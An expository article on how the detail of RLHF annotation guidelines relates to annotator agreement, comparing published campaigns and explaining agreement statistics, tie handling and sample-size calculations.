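# How the detail of annotation guidelines affects agreement in comparisons of language-model outputs

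## What annotators are asked to do and how detailed their instructions are

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments of their outputs. Developers use it for qualities that people can recognise more easily than define, such as the helpfulness of an answer or the faithfulness of a summary. Annotators, whom papers also call labelers, raters or crowdworkers, see two or more outputs for the same prompt and choose which is better. Each choice is a comparison, and written annotation guidelines tell annotators how to judge. Developers use many comparisons to train a reward model to predict what people will prefer, then train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

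Annotators who see the same pair of outputs often disagree. One remedy is to tell them more precisely what to look for. Published guidelines range from four bullet points to documents with ranked criteria, scoring rubrics and worked examples. It is hard to tell whether longer guidelines produce more agreement, because researchers who write them usually also select, train and supervise their annotators.

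### From a comparison to a reward model

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI gave annotators a simple comparison task. An annotator saw a Reddit post with two short summaries, A and B, and marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one was better than the other. Some summaries were written by language models and others by the person who wrote the post. Most pairs went to a single annotator because the researchers preferred collecting more comparisons to repeating them, and they collected about 65,000 in total.

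For Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), annotators chatted with a model that offered two responses at every turn. They picked one, and the conversation continued from there. Scales differ between campaigns. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, Lambert describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale that allows no tie, and notes that researchers commonly reduce the answer to a binary label before training.

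In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, OpenAI work that preceded the summarization project, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) first asked annotators to rate each output from 1 to 10. They switched to asking for the best of four outputs because good annotators used the scale differently and an annotator's ratings drifted as the model under training changed.

The reward model takes a prompt *x* and an output *y* and returns one number, the score *r*(*x*, *y*). For a pair of outputs *y*₀ and *y*₁, of which the annotator preferred *y*ᵢ, Stiennon and colleagues minimised

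$$\text{loss}(r_\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_0,\,y_1,\,i)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_i) - r_\theta(x,y_{1-i})\big)\Big]$$

Here *D* is the set of human judgments, 𝔼 is the average over that set, θ stands for the reward model's adjustable parameters, and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the difference between two scores into a probability. The reward model gives the annotator's choice a probability of 0.5 if the scores are equal, about 0.73 if the preferred output scores 1 point higher, and about 0.95 if it scores 3 points higher. The loss falls as this difference grows. Ziegler and colleagues used the same idea for four options. They calculated the probability of the chosen output by dividing its exponentiated score by the sum of all four exponentiated scores, which reduces to the expression above when there are two options.

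Label noise matters because the formula depends only on the recorded choice. If careful annotators would pick A nine times in ten, the loss is lowest at a gap of about 2.2, but careless labels that reduce A's share to six in ten would shrink that gap to about 0.4.

### The forms that detail takes

Guidelines can be detailed in several ways that length alone does not distinguish. Each row below gives an instruction from one of the three campaigns.

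| Form of detail | Instruction | Campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Naming a criterion | Clarity: the summary should be reader-friendly and express its ideas clearly | Stiennon and colleagues |
| Ordering the criteria | Those nearer the top of the list generally weigh more | Stiennon and colleagues |
| Defining score levels | For accuracy, 7 means no incorrect statement or misleading implication, and 1 means wholly wrong | Stiennon and colleagues |
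| Giving labelled examples | A sample answer that invents a flight price, with the comment that annotators should never reward it | Bai and colleagues |
| Settling a conflict | Never choose a sexually explicit continuation as the most positive one, even if its mood is cheerful | Ziegler and colleagues |
| Settling a near-tie | If both responses are equally good or bad, choose a button near the middle of the scale | Bai and colleagues |
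| Answering frequent questions | When to give a 6 for accuracy | Stiennon and colleagues |

Comparisons are difficult mainly because criteria conflict. Ziegler and colleagues observed that an annotator may know whether a summary is accurate, is grammatical and covers the main points, and still struggle to choose among summaries that each fail on some criterion. They, too, found it hard to choose consistently.

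Stiennon and colleagues describe a comparison they chose for its difficulty, between two summaries of a Reddit post. The poster is anxious about shopping for a wedding dress without her mother, who left when she was 14. One summary mentions doubts about trying on dresses and about the bridal party, which the researchers count as inaccurate because she never quite expresses them. The other says she expects to cry and offend her future mother-in-law, which is accurate but leaves out most of the post. Four annotators chose the first summary and three the second. All seven may have understood "accurate" and "covers the post" in the same way, so a sharper definition of either would not necessarily have changed any choices, but a rule about which takes priority might have.

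### Three campaigns from 2019 to 2022

Ziegler and colleagues gave annotators four bullets on judging Reddit summaries. A good summary "is useful and a good summary in general", states the important points accurately and makes sense on its own. A bad one includes information that the post does not contain. The first bullet is close to circular, and the list does not rank the criteria or explain how to judge a fuller summary that contains a small error. It also does not mention copying, and the trained models later copied whole sentences. For news articles, the researchers added a fifth bullet against quotations that do not appear verbatim in the article.

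Ziegler and colleagues hired annotators through Scale AI, a data-labelling company, and sent it about 100 labelled example comparisons of their own along with the bullets. The written guidelines were very short, but the examples added a fair amount of guidance, so a reader who sees only the bullets will underestimate how much the company received.

A year later, Stiennon and colleagues, an overlapping team working on the same kind of summary, tried to fix a problem with the earlier work, in which annotators had approved of summaries that the researchers thought fairly poor. Before drafting guidelines for a larger group, the researchers did many comparisons themselves, hired a few annotators and talked through the disagreements. The draft began with a description of Reddit and a table translating its slang. It then gave six criteria in rough order of weight, each explained by a question or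 two: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. Annotators also received a labelled example of a comparison.

The researchers wrote that "there aren't hard and fast rules for trading off different dimensions", and that annotators would learn to make these trade-offs through practice and feedback on the project's website. The six criteria therefore clarified what annotators should look at more than which summary they should prefer.

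The same team wrote much firmer guidelines for evaluating finished models. Annotators rated single summaries from 1 to 7 on coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, using a rubric that described what earns a 1, a 4 or a 7. A summary containing any detail the post does not mention, however small, could score no more than 5 for accuracy. The guidelines also included sample summaries with the team's own scores and explanations, and answers to questions that the first annotators had raised. These guidelines, the most detailed in the project, did not apply to the comparisons that trained the reward model.

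Bai and colleagues, by contrast, deliberately let annotators rely largely on their own intuitions. They wrote that their aim was to test a training method, not to prescribe what "helpful" and "harmful" mean. In the helpfulness task, annotators chose the more helpful and honest response. In the harmfulness task, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and chose the more harmful response. The researchers thought human feedback has its greatest advantage where people hold complex intuitions that are easy to elicit but difficult to formalise. They also hoped that a large and varied set of judgments would be worth as much as a smaller set they had checked more closely.

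Annotators had more than intuition to guide them in the helpfulness task, because the instructions linked to a page of advanced guidelines with two sample questions and commented answers to each. One question is about introducing a new dog to a cat. In their comments, the researchers mark down an answer that cites a made-up statistic, another that points to a website the model probably invented, and a third in which the assistant claims to have a son who is good with animals. They praise an answer that recommends a slow, supervised introduction and professional help if trouble starts. The page also gives the rule for near-ties. Bai and colleagues discarded every comparison in which the annotator expressed the weakest available preference, so an annotator who followed that rule as far as the scale allowed removed the pair from the training set.

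### Guidelines since 2025

Developers now write guidelines longer than any of these, but mostly keep them private. Lambert describes buyers and vendors of preference data agreeing on "intricate documents with extensive details, corner cases, and priorities". He adds that as of 2026 nobody had released an open model together with fully open human preference data and the methods behind it. Most public guidelines come from research papers, whose annotation campaigns are smaller and often collect data to test models or automatic judges instead of training a flagship system.

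*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) reproduces in full the guidelines given to 16 annotators, who compared long research reports that AI systems had written in answer to the same query. Much of the detail concerns how to read the reports. Annotators first list the information needs in the query. They then read each report from start to finish without comparing the two, and reread them side by side on four dimensions before choosing. The researchers imposed this order because annotators tend to commit themselves after skimming the first few paragraphs. The guidelines list positive and negative signals for each dimension, but the final choice is still which report is better "taken as a whole". Annotators cannot declare a tie and must write down the main reason for their choice.

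*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) likewise prescribes a routine. Annotators think about what they would want from an answer, skim the source document, highlight the passages they like and dislike in both responses, tick reasons, and finally choose between the two. The older guidelines mostly lacked this kind of detail. Such a routine can make annotators more careful without giving them a shared standard.

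Other recent guidelines are meant to remove the conflict between criteria altogether. In *PADMÉ* (2026), which concerns conversations with AI agents (models that use tools to carry out a task), annotators judge each pair on one named criterion and ignore everything else, so a conversation can win even if it fails the task. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test set for language models that act as judges, annotators choose separately for relevance, naturalness, truthfulness and safety, and write two or three sentences in support of each choice. A fifth question asks which response is best overall, so annotators must again weigh the criteria against each other. The guidelines in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) instruct annotators to disregard formatting symbols in the raw text and not to assume that A and B always stand for the same two models.

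Some recent studies still use short guidelines, sometimes deliberately. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), annotators simply rated on a five-point scale which answer they would rather receive, and the researchers avoided presenting more personalised answers as better. The researchers were studying whether people like it when a model draws on what it remembers about them, so a criterion on personalisation would have decided the result in advance.

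### What comes with the written text

Stiennon and colleagues told annotators that they would learn the trade-offs through practice and feedback, and they provided a great deal of both beyond the written instructions. Every annotator began with paid training on a shared set of comparisons. For some of these, the website immediately showed which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Only annotators who met a threshold for speed and for agreement with the researchers stayed on. After that, between 10 and 20 percent of each person's work came from a shared pool, so that the researchers could check agreement and show people the cases where they had differed. The researchers also ran a chat room for difficult comparisons, held office hours, and occasionally had video calls with individual annotators. They dismissed the weakest performers.

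For Ziegler and colleagues, Scale AI first taught the task to a few trusted annotators and collected items on which several of them agreed. It then mixed those items into its freelancers' work and removed the freelancers who did badly on them. Bai and colleagues selected annotators by the quality of their own writing, guessing that people who held more interesting conversations would also judge responses better. They did not filter anyone by agreement, but they talked with their regular annotators every day on Slack and discussed awkward cases as these came up. Current commercial practice also combines written instructions with supervision. In Lambert's account of a typical contract, the data arrives in weekly batches, the first weeks are used for calibration, and the buyer expects to discard more of the early data.

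These measures affect agreement in different ways. Feedback and conversation can teach annotators what the researchers meant, much as a better document might. Selection raises agreement even if nobody learns anything, because the annotators who remain are those who agree with the researchers more often, whatever the guidelines contain. Annotators matched the researchers' choices about 77 percent of the time on one subset of Stiennon's data and about 63 percent of the time in Bai's. That difference reflects the paid training, the agreement threshold, the office hours and the difference in difficulty between judging a two-line summary and judging a turn in an open-ended conversation, as well as any effect of the six criteria and a labelled example.

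## How an agreement rate is calculated and when two rates can be compared

A gap between two agreement rates is evidence about guidelines only if both rates measure the same thing, which they often do not. Researchers differ in how many options they offer, how they score ties and whose answers they compare. Each of these choices can change the rate by ten points or more under identical instructions.

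### Percent agreement and the correction for guessing

The agreement rate *A* is the percentage of items on which two judges give the same answer, counting only the items both have judged. If two annotators compare the same 200 pairs of outputs and choose the same one in 146 of them, *A* is 73 percent.

When more than two people annotate an item, researchers usually count the pairs of annotators who agree. The seven annotators who split four to three over the wedding-dress summaries form 21 pairs. In six of those pairs both people chose the first summary, and in three both chose the second, so agreement on that item is 9/21, or 43 percent.

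Two people who ignore the text and guess will agree half the time on two options and a quarter of the time on four. Chance-corrected agreement rescales *A* so that guessing gives 0 and perfect agreement gives 1. For *k* options that guessers would pick equally often, it is

$$\frac{A - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}$$

Correcting 73 percent agreement on two options for chance gives (0.73 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.46. In the 2019 OpenAI study, two authors agreed on the best of four Reddit summaries 61 percent of the time, a rate that Ziegler and colleagues called low. Chance agreement on four options is 25 percent, so the corrected figure is 0.36/0.75 = 0.48. This is equivalent to 74 percent agreement on two options (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.48).

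This conversion is rough because it assumes that annotators either know the answer to an item or guess evenly among all the options. Real annotators usually rule out the bad options and hesitate over the rest. Suppose that two of four summaries are good and two are bad, and that everyone prefers any good one to any bad one but chooses at random between summaries of the same kind. Two such annotators choose the same best summary half the time, a corrected agreement of 0.33. If they compared the six possible pairs instead, they would always agree on four and agree half the time on the other two. That is 83 percent agreement, or 0.67 corrected, which is twice as high even though their opinions are the same. The choice formula that Ziegler and colleagues used to train their reward model also implies that, when outputs differ little in score, corrected agreement on four options is about half that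 on two. Their two authors might therefore have agreed on more than 74 percent of pairs.

### Kappa, alpha and AC

The formula above assumes that guessers would use every option equally often. Three other measures estimate chance agreement from the labels themselves. All three have the form (*A* − *A*ₑ)/(1 − *A*ₑ), where *A*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, but each calculates *A*ₑ differently.

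Cohen's kappa is for two fixed judges. It assumes that each judge guesses at their own usual rates, so *A*ₑ is the sum, over the options, of the first judge's share for that option times the second judge's share. If both annotators choose output A 70 percent of the time, *A*ₑ is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, and an agreement of 73 percent gives a kappa of 0.36, compared with 0.46 if both chose each output half the time. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of expert aesthetic judgments, found that the share of comparisons won by A ranged from 52.8 to 70.0 percent across annotators.

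Krippendorff's alpha compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement between labels drawn at random from the pooled labels of all annotators. It therefore treats annotators as interchangeable. It allows any number of annotators, and they need not all label the same items, which suits large campaigns. Researchers can also set a distance between answers, so that a 1 against a 9 on a nine-point scale counts as a worse disagreement than a 4 against a 5. The result then depends on the distance they set.

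The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed his AC coefficients for data in which one answer dominates. The basic version, AC1, assumes that annotators guess only on hard items. Its *A*ₑ is the sum of π(1 − π) over the options, divided by *k* − 1, where π is the average share of labels that an option receives. This value falls as labels concentrate on one option because, under AC1's assumption, a lopsided distribution implies that most items were easy. A second version, AC2, gives partial credit for near misses on ordered scales.

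When annotators use all options equally often, all these measures come out the same, apart from a small-sample adjustment in alpha. They part ways when one answer is much more common than the others, as a check by Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *PairPref*, shows. PairPref is a benchmark that tests whether AI assistants know when a remembered preference should guide an answer. Two annotators checked 400 situations from it and marked whether the user's request was natural and answerable in each. One accepted 397 and the other 394. Their three and six rejections did not overlap, so they agreed on 391 of the 400, or 97.75 percent. Chance agreement at those rates is

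$$\frac{397}{400}\cdot\frac{394}{400} + \frac{3}{400}\cdot\frac{6}{400} = 0.9777$$

and kappa is (0.9775 − 0.9777)/(1 − 0.9777) = −0.010. The other measures, calculated from the same counts, disagree widely.

| Measure | How it estimates chance agreement | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | No correction | 97.75% |
| Correction for two equal options | Both annotators guess evenly | 0.96 |
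| Cohen's kappa | Each annotator guesses at their own rates | −0.01 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Random draws from the pooled labels | −0.01 |
| Gwet's AC1 | Annotators guess only on hard items | 0.98 |

These figures are all correct. The two annotators agreed that nearly every request was fine, but they showed no ability to pick out the same bad ones. Kappa is the figure to use if the check is meant to find the bad ones. Both annotators also said that all 400 preferences were still valid, so agreement was 100 percent and kappa was undefined, because the formula divides zero by zero. On whether the preference should apply, a question that the benchmark's design splits about evenly between yes and no, 99.25 percent agreement gave a kappa of 0.985.

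When researchers compare two outputs, shuffling which one appears as A mostly prevents one label from dominating and lowering kappa. The problem can return if they record the winner by the name of its system. Suppose two annotators each prefer the stronger of two systems 90 percent of the time and agree on 86 percent of pairs. If the researchers record these judgments by position, A or B, chance agreement is 50 percent and kappa is 0.72. If they record the same judgments by system, chance agreement is 82 percent and kappa is 0.22.

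A ranking by raw agreement can also reverse under kappa. In *FFE-HALLU*, Hosseini, Yousefzadeh and Yaghoobzadeh (2026) had two native speakers sort models' Persian translations of English idioms into correct, incorrect and invented. The annotators agreed on 95.85 percent of outputs from Qwen3-235B, with a kappa of 0.58, and on 90.16 percent of outputs from GPT-4.1, with a kappa of 0.80. The final human labels put 94 percent of Qwen's translations in the invented category, so someone who wrote "invented" every time would have matched 94 percent of those labels.

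### What changes the rate under the same guidelines

Researchers have the most freedom to report different numbers from the same labels when they choose how to count ties. Suppose two annotators judge 100 pairs and may declare a tie. They choose the same output in 56 pairs and opposite outputs in 16. In 24 pairs only one of them declares a tie, 12 pairs for each annotator, and in the other four both do. The table shows four ways to score these answers. The guessing column is calculated as if each annotator declared ties at their actual rate of 16 percent and otherwise picked A or B at random.

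| Treatment of ties | Agreement rate | Rate from guessing | Chance-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count exact matches among A, B and tie | 60% | 38% | 0.36 |
| Replace each tie with a coin flip | 70% | 50% | 0.40 |
| Give half a point when only one annotator declares a tie | 72% | 51% | 0.43 |
| Drop every pair with a tie | 78% | 50% | 0.56 |

Dropping ties has the largest effect on the agreement rate, and chance correction does not undo it, because the remaining pairs are easier to judge. Dropping comparisons in which an annotator expressed only a weak preference should raise the rate for the same reason.

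In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) used the half-point rule. Their annotators, 18 researchers and students, chose among five answers, rating either response clearly or slightly better or calling a tie. Wang and colleagues merged "clearly better" with "slightly better" before calculating agreement, and they reported a rate of 0.72. The same answers would have given a lower rate without the merging and the half points.

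Published tables rarely adjust agreement rates for chance, the number of possible answers or the treatment of ties. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) lists the published agreement between human judges for several benchmarks of AI-written research reports. The figures run from 55 to 84 percent, except for one Cohen's kappa of 0.87. With two evenly used options, that kappa corresponds to about 94 percent agreement, well above the 84 percent entry. The 55 percent comes from the paper's own study, in which experts awarded gold, silver and bronze medals to three reports at a time and could declare ties. If this figure counts exact matches among three answers that guessers would choose equally often, agreement corrected for chance is about 0.33. If it comes from two-way choices with ties left out, the corrected value is 0.10, which is barely better than guessing.

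When ties are allowed, annotators also differ in how often they declare them. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, some annotators never declared a tie and one did so in 25.7 percent of comparisons, and those who declared more ties agreed less with the group's consensus. The researchers suggest that excessive ties obscure real differences in quality. Some of the link may be arithmetic, since a tie gives less information about the order of two items than a choice does.

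The agreement rate depends at least as much on how close the paired outputs are in quality. Ziegler and colleagues observed that even labelers who understand the task in the same way often disagree on similar outputs, which made up much of their data because the outputs in each comparison came from one model. The reward model's probability formula can be used to estimate the size of this effect. If two annotators each independently choose the better output with probability *p*, they agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². Equal outputs give 50 percent agreement, a gap of 1 point in score gives 61 percent, and a gap of 3 points gives 91 percent. The same annotators using the same guidelines could therefore agree anywhere from 50 to 91 percent of the time, depending on which pairs the researcher chose. Hosseini and colleagues found a similar effect with idioms. Weak models produced obvious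 fabrications, while strong models produced borderline cases that annotators judged less consistently.

The agreement rate also depends on whose answers the researchers compare. Suppose that on a set of pairs, researchers give the right answer 90 percent of the time, annotators give it 75 percent of the time, and everyone's errors are independent. Two annotators will then agree on 62.5 percent of pairs, an annotator and a researcher on 70 percent, and two researchers on 82 percent. A campaign that reports agreement between annotators and researchers will therefore look better than an equally good one that reports agreement between annotators.

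Real annotators do not always follow this order, because their errors are not independent. Ziegler and colleagues measured all three combinations using choices among four options.

| Who is compared | Positive continuations of a story | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Two labelers | 38 ± 2% | 46 ± 2% |
| An author and a labeler | 44 ± 5% | 38 ± 5% |
| Two authors | 62 ± 5% | 61 ± 5% |

On the summaries, labelers agreed with each other more than with the authors. A habit that the labelers shared and the authors lacked could explain this, and the researchers suspected that some labelers were checking mainly for copied sentences. But the difference is only about one and a half times its margin of error, so it may be due to chance. Anyone quoting these figures should use the table in the paper's appendix, because the main text gives 38 and 46 percent as the agreement between authors and labelers.

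Comparing one label with a majority label also raises the rate. If annotators each choose the better of two outputs 80 percent of the time, two of them agree on 68 percent of pairs, and one of them agrees with the majority label of three others on 74 percent. If the annotator belongs to the group of three that sets the majority label, the figure is 84 percent, because the annotator's own vote helps decide that label. People who guess at random match the majority of their own group of three 75 percent of the time, so a 75 percent rate calculated this way may reflect only guessing.

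### Sampling error and the number of pairs needed

An agreement rate from a sample of *n* items has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)}{n}}$$

The true rate lies within about two standard errors of the measured one in 95 percent of samples. In Ziegler and colleagues' study, two authors each labelled 100 queries for each task. For an agreement rate of 61 percent, the formula gives a standard error of 4.9 points, which matches the ± 5 in the table, so the true rate could plausibly be from 51 to 71 percent. After the conversion to two options, that range is about 68 to 80 percent. Wang and colleagues calculated their rate of 72 percent from about 120 pairs, so the range is roughly 64 to 80 percent.

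These ranges are too narrow when the items are not independent. In Ziegler's table, five people answered each of 100 queries, which gives ten pairs of labels per query and 1,000 in all. The table's ± 2 for labelers is what the formula gives for 1,000 pairs. But the ten pairs on one query all depend on how hard that query is, so they provide less information than pairs from ten separate queries would, and the real margin is wider. Lu and colleagues had a similar problem because their 400 situations came in 200 pairs. They handled it by resampling whole pairs of situations 5,000 times, and the resulting interval was 98.25 to 100 percent around their 99.25.

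Comparing two sets of guidelines takes far more data than estimating one rate. Suppose that annotators reach 73 percent agreement with short guidelines and 77 percent with long ones, and that a researcher wants an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. With two independent groups, each judging its own pairs, the number of doubly labelled pairs each group needs is

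$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.73 \times 0.27 + 0.77 \times 0.23)}{(0.77 - 0.73)^2} \approx 1{,}800$$

where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80 percent chance of detection. Since two people label each pair, the whole experiment takes more than 7,000 judgments. A ten-point difference, between 63 and 73 percent, would need only about 340 pairs per group.

Giving both groups the same pairs reduces the number of pairs needed to detect a difference in agreement rates, because a pair that is hard under one set of guidelines tends to be hard under the other. The number needed then depends on how many pairs produce agreement under only one set. If 12 percent of pairs produce agreement only under the long guidelines and 8 percent only under the short ones, the rates differ by four points, and about 980 pairs, or some 3,900 judgments, are enough to detect the difference. If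 agreement on a pair under one set of guidelines were unrelated to agreement under the other, using the same pairs would not reduce the number needed.

These calculations don't account for differences between the people in the two groups. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* reports rank correlations of 0.78 to 0.92 between individual annotators' orderings of the items and the group's consensus, where 1 means the same order. If each group has only a few people, one unusual annotator can produce a four-point difference that has nothing to do with the guidelines. Labelling more pairs will not correct for this, so an experiment on guidelines also needs enough annotators in each group.

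## Agreement rates that preference campaigns have reported

The teams behind the best-known preference datasets calculated agreement to check their labels, not to test guidelines. Each team wrote instructions for its own task, and some calculated agreement only after the work was over. The OpenAI campaign whose instructions had four bullets reported much lower agreement than its successor, which used six criteria. But a bare request to pick the more helpful answer produced as much agreement among annotators as the six criteria did. Annotators agreed with researchers more often in campaigns with fuller instructions, though those campaigns also gave annotators more feedback.

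*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3, to follow users' requests. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked four to nine outputs for each prompt, so each ranking contained between six and 36 comparisons. Most of the prompts came from customers trying out earlier versions of the model, and they ranged from story writing to questions about a document.

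### The published rates

| Campaign and task | Instructions and training | People compared | Published rate | 95% range | Chance-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019: best of four Reddit summaries | Four bullets, about 100 labelled examples, the contractor's own quality checks | Two annotators | 46 ± 2% | 42–50% | 0.28 |
| | | Annotator and author | 38 ± 5% | 28–48% | 0.17 |
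| | | Two authors | 61 ± 5% | 51–71% | 0.48 |
| Same campaign: most positive of four story continuations | Two bullets, about 50 labelled examples, same checks | Two annotators | 38 ± 2% | 34–42% | 0.17 |
| | | Annotator and author | 44 ± 5% | 34–54% | 0.25 |
| | | Two authors | 62 ± 5% | 52–72% | 0.49 |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020: better of two Reddit summaries by one model | Six criteria, a labelled example, paid training, selection by agreement, regular feedback | Annotator and researcher | 77 ± 2% | 73–81% | 0.54 |
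| | | Two researchers | 73 ± 4% | 65–81% | 0.46 |
| Same campaign: all training comparisons | As above | Annotator and researcher | 73 ± 3% | 67–79% | 0.46 |
| | | Two annotators | 72% | not given | 0.44 |
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022: ranking of four to nine answers | Detailed instructions revised along the way, screening test, chat room | Two training annotators | 72.6 ± 1.5% | 71–74% | 0.45 |
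| | Same vendors, no screening test | Two held-out annotators | 77.3 ± 1.3% | 76–79% | 0.55 |
| Bai and colleagues, 2022: better of two chat responses | Light instructions, a linked page of commented answers, no selection by agreement | Annotator and researcher | about 63% | 58–68% | 0.26 |
| Wang and colleagues, 2023: better of two answers, ties allowed | A request to choose the more helpful answer; researchers and students as annotators | Two annotators | 72% | 64–80% | 0.44 |
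| Hwang and colleagues, 2026: medals for three research reports, ties allowed | Expert annotators | Two experts | 55% | not given | 0.10 to 0.33 |

The published margins use different measures. Stiennon and colleagues report one standard error, and Ziegler and colleagues appear to do the same, judging by their sample size. Ouyang and colleagues report 95 percent confidence intervals, so their ± 1.5 corresponds to about ± 0.8 in the other two papers. The table gives 95 percent ranges for all the campaigns so that they can be compared. The ranges for Bai's and Wang's campaigns are based on approximate sample sizes of 320 and 120 comparisons.

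The last column uses the correction for equally likely options, with each pair within an InstructGPT ranking counted as a choice between two. For Wang's campaign, the calculation assumes that guessers would reach 50 percent, which is close to what the half-point rule for ties gives.

The 77 percent agreement between annotators and researchers in the main text of Stiennon's paper comes from pairs of summaries written by one model with 1.3 billion parameters. The researchers used that subset because they had labelled more of it than of any other. Their estimate for the whole training set, weighted by how much work each annotator did, is 73 percent. In the final evaluations of the trained models, annotators agreed 73 percent of the time both with researchers and with each other. All the rates between annotators and researchers leave out comparisons in which either person was indifferent, which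 should raise them for the same reason that dropping ties does.

On that subset, annotators agreed with researchers 77 percent of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73 percent of the time. The difference has a standard error of about 4.5 points, so it may be due to chance. If it is real, selection could explain it, since the team kept annotators partly because they agreed with the researchers but did not choose the participating researchers that way.

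Stiennon's team also found that, where they had enough repeated labels, taking the most common answer from three annotators instead of one raised agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 percent. The instructions were unchanged, and many of the gaps between campaigns in the table are no larger than this five-point gain.

### From four bullets to six criteria

Annotators agreed with researchers 38 percent of the time in Ziegler's campaign and more than 70 percent of the time in Stiennon's, whose instructions had six criteria instead of four bullets. Overlapping teams at OpenAI ran both campaigns, and the annotators judged the same kind of summary. This looks like the best case for detailed guidelines, but nearly everything else about the work also changed, so the guidelines may not explain all of the increase.

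| | Ziegler's campaign, 2019 | Stiennon's campaign, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | Four bullets | Six ranked criteria, a guide to Reddit slang, a labelled comparison |
| Choice | One of four summaries | A nine-point scale between two summaries |
| Indifference | Annotators had to pick one | Indifferent answers left out of the rate |
| Summaries | Up to 75 tokens (words or parts of words), by a model with no training in summarizing | Under 48 tokens, by models trained on human-written summaries |
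| Annotators | Freelancers whom Scale AI managed | Workers from Upwork, Scale and Lionbridge, paid by the hour and managed by the researchers |
| Selection | Hidden test items with answers from Scale's trusted workers | Speed and agreement with the researchers |
| Feedback | Through Scale | Directly from the researchers, during training and afterwards |
| Timing | During the model's training run | In large batches between training runs |
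| Reading order | No fixed order | Annotators wrote down what each summary seemed to mean before they saw the post |

The number of options alone could account for the rise in agreement between annotators. Ziegler's annotators chose among four summaries and agreed 46 percent of the time, or 0.28 after correction for chance. Stiennon's annotators compared two summaries and agreed 72 percent of the time. The same opinions can produce about twice as much corrected agreement on two options as on four, so Ziegler's rate could be equivalent to anywhere from 64 to 78 percent on pairs, a range that includes Stiennon's result.

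Agreement between annotators and researchers rose by more than the change in the number of options can easily explain. The 2019 rate of 38 percent corresponds to between 59 and 67 percent on pairs, while the 2020 rates were 73 percent overall and 77 percent on one subset. The original 38 percent has a standard error of five points, so the improvement is uncertain, but at least part of it is probably real. The larger change was therefore in how closely annotators' judgments matched the researchers'.

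Stiennon's team had set out to raise this same agreement between annotators and researchers. Fuller criteria could have raised it, and so could telling annotators which summary the researchers had picked and why. Dismissing annotators who kept picking the other summary would also have raised it.

The timing of the labelling probably mattered because it determined whether anyone could correct mistakes. In 2019 the language model's training run needed a continuous supply of labels. The software kept at least 1,000 requests waiting with Scale, paused training when labels fell behind, and retrained the reward model 19 times. Ziegler and colleagues wrote that by the time Scale identified a poor worker, some of that person's labels might already have gone into the reward model. They used the same fast turnaround to collect data for their simpler experiments, although those needed no live labelling.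 They blamed data quality for the limits of their results and planned to switch to collecting labels in batches, which Stiennon's team did.

The summaries also changed. In 2019 the authors checked 30 summaries from the model before its training on human feedback and found that 24 made unsupported statements. The agreement figures came from that same model's outputs, so annotators often had to choose the least bad of four summaries that each misreported the post. By 2020 the models had first been trained on human-written summaries. It is hard to guess which set of outputs makes agreement easier. A glaring error can settle a comparison quickly, but when four summaries have different glaring errors, people have to decide which error is worst.

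Stiennon and colleagues had annotators write down their reading of a summary before seeing the post, because a person who has just read the post fills in whatever a vague summary leaves out. This step changed the procedure, though a reader could mistake it for a detail of the criteria. Two annotators who both notice that a sentence is ambiguous are more likely to mark it down, whatever their instructions say about clarity.

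The researchers' agreement with each other on summaries hardly changed between the two campaigns, with a corrected rate of 0.48 between two authors in 2019 and 0.46 between two researchers in 2020. If the 2019 figure understates agreement because it comes from four-option comparisons, agreement may have fallen. The 2020 researchers had written the fuller criteria, and few people could have known them better, but on comparisons they had not discussed beforehand they agreed no more than the 2019 authors had. The criteria might still have helped outsiders judge as the researchers did, but the researchers' agreement with each other does not measure that.

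Ziegler's campaign allows a smaller comparison between two tasks that had the same company, fast turnaround and number of options. Annotators judging story continuations chose the most positive and happy one, while those judging summaries had to balance accuracy against coverage. Annotators agreed on 38 percent of the continuations and 46 percent of the summaries, although the narrower question about continuations should have been easier to agree on. The authors' rates were nearly the same for both tasks, at 62 and 61 percent. If some annotators did check mainly for copied sentences, that shortcut would raise agreement on summaries regardless of the guidelines.

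### The low rate at Anthropic

Bai and colleagues let annotators use their own judgment and did not select them based on agreement. The annotators agreed with the researchers about 63 percent of the time, which Bai and colleagues call poor compared with the two OpenAI campaigns. This is ten points below Stiennon's 73 percent, a gap of about two and a half standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. However, several differences besides the instructions could have produced it.

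Bai and colleagues recruited workers on Upwork and on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where they accepted only workers in the United States with the platform's "master" qualification. They looked at the roughly 20 people who had produced about 80 percent of the early data and kept those whose conversations were sophisticated and varied. Mechanical Turk supplied about 80 percent of the data. The researchers found it easier to encourage careful conversations on Upwork, where they could pay by the hour, but Mechanical Turk workers were much faster.

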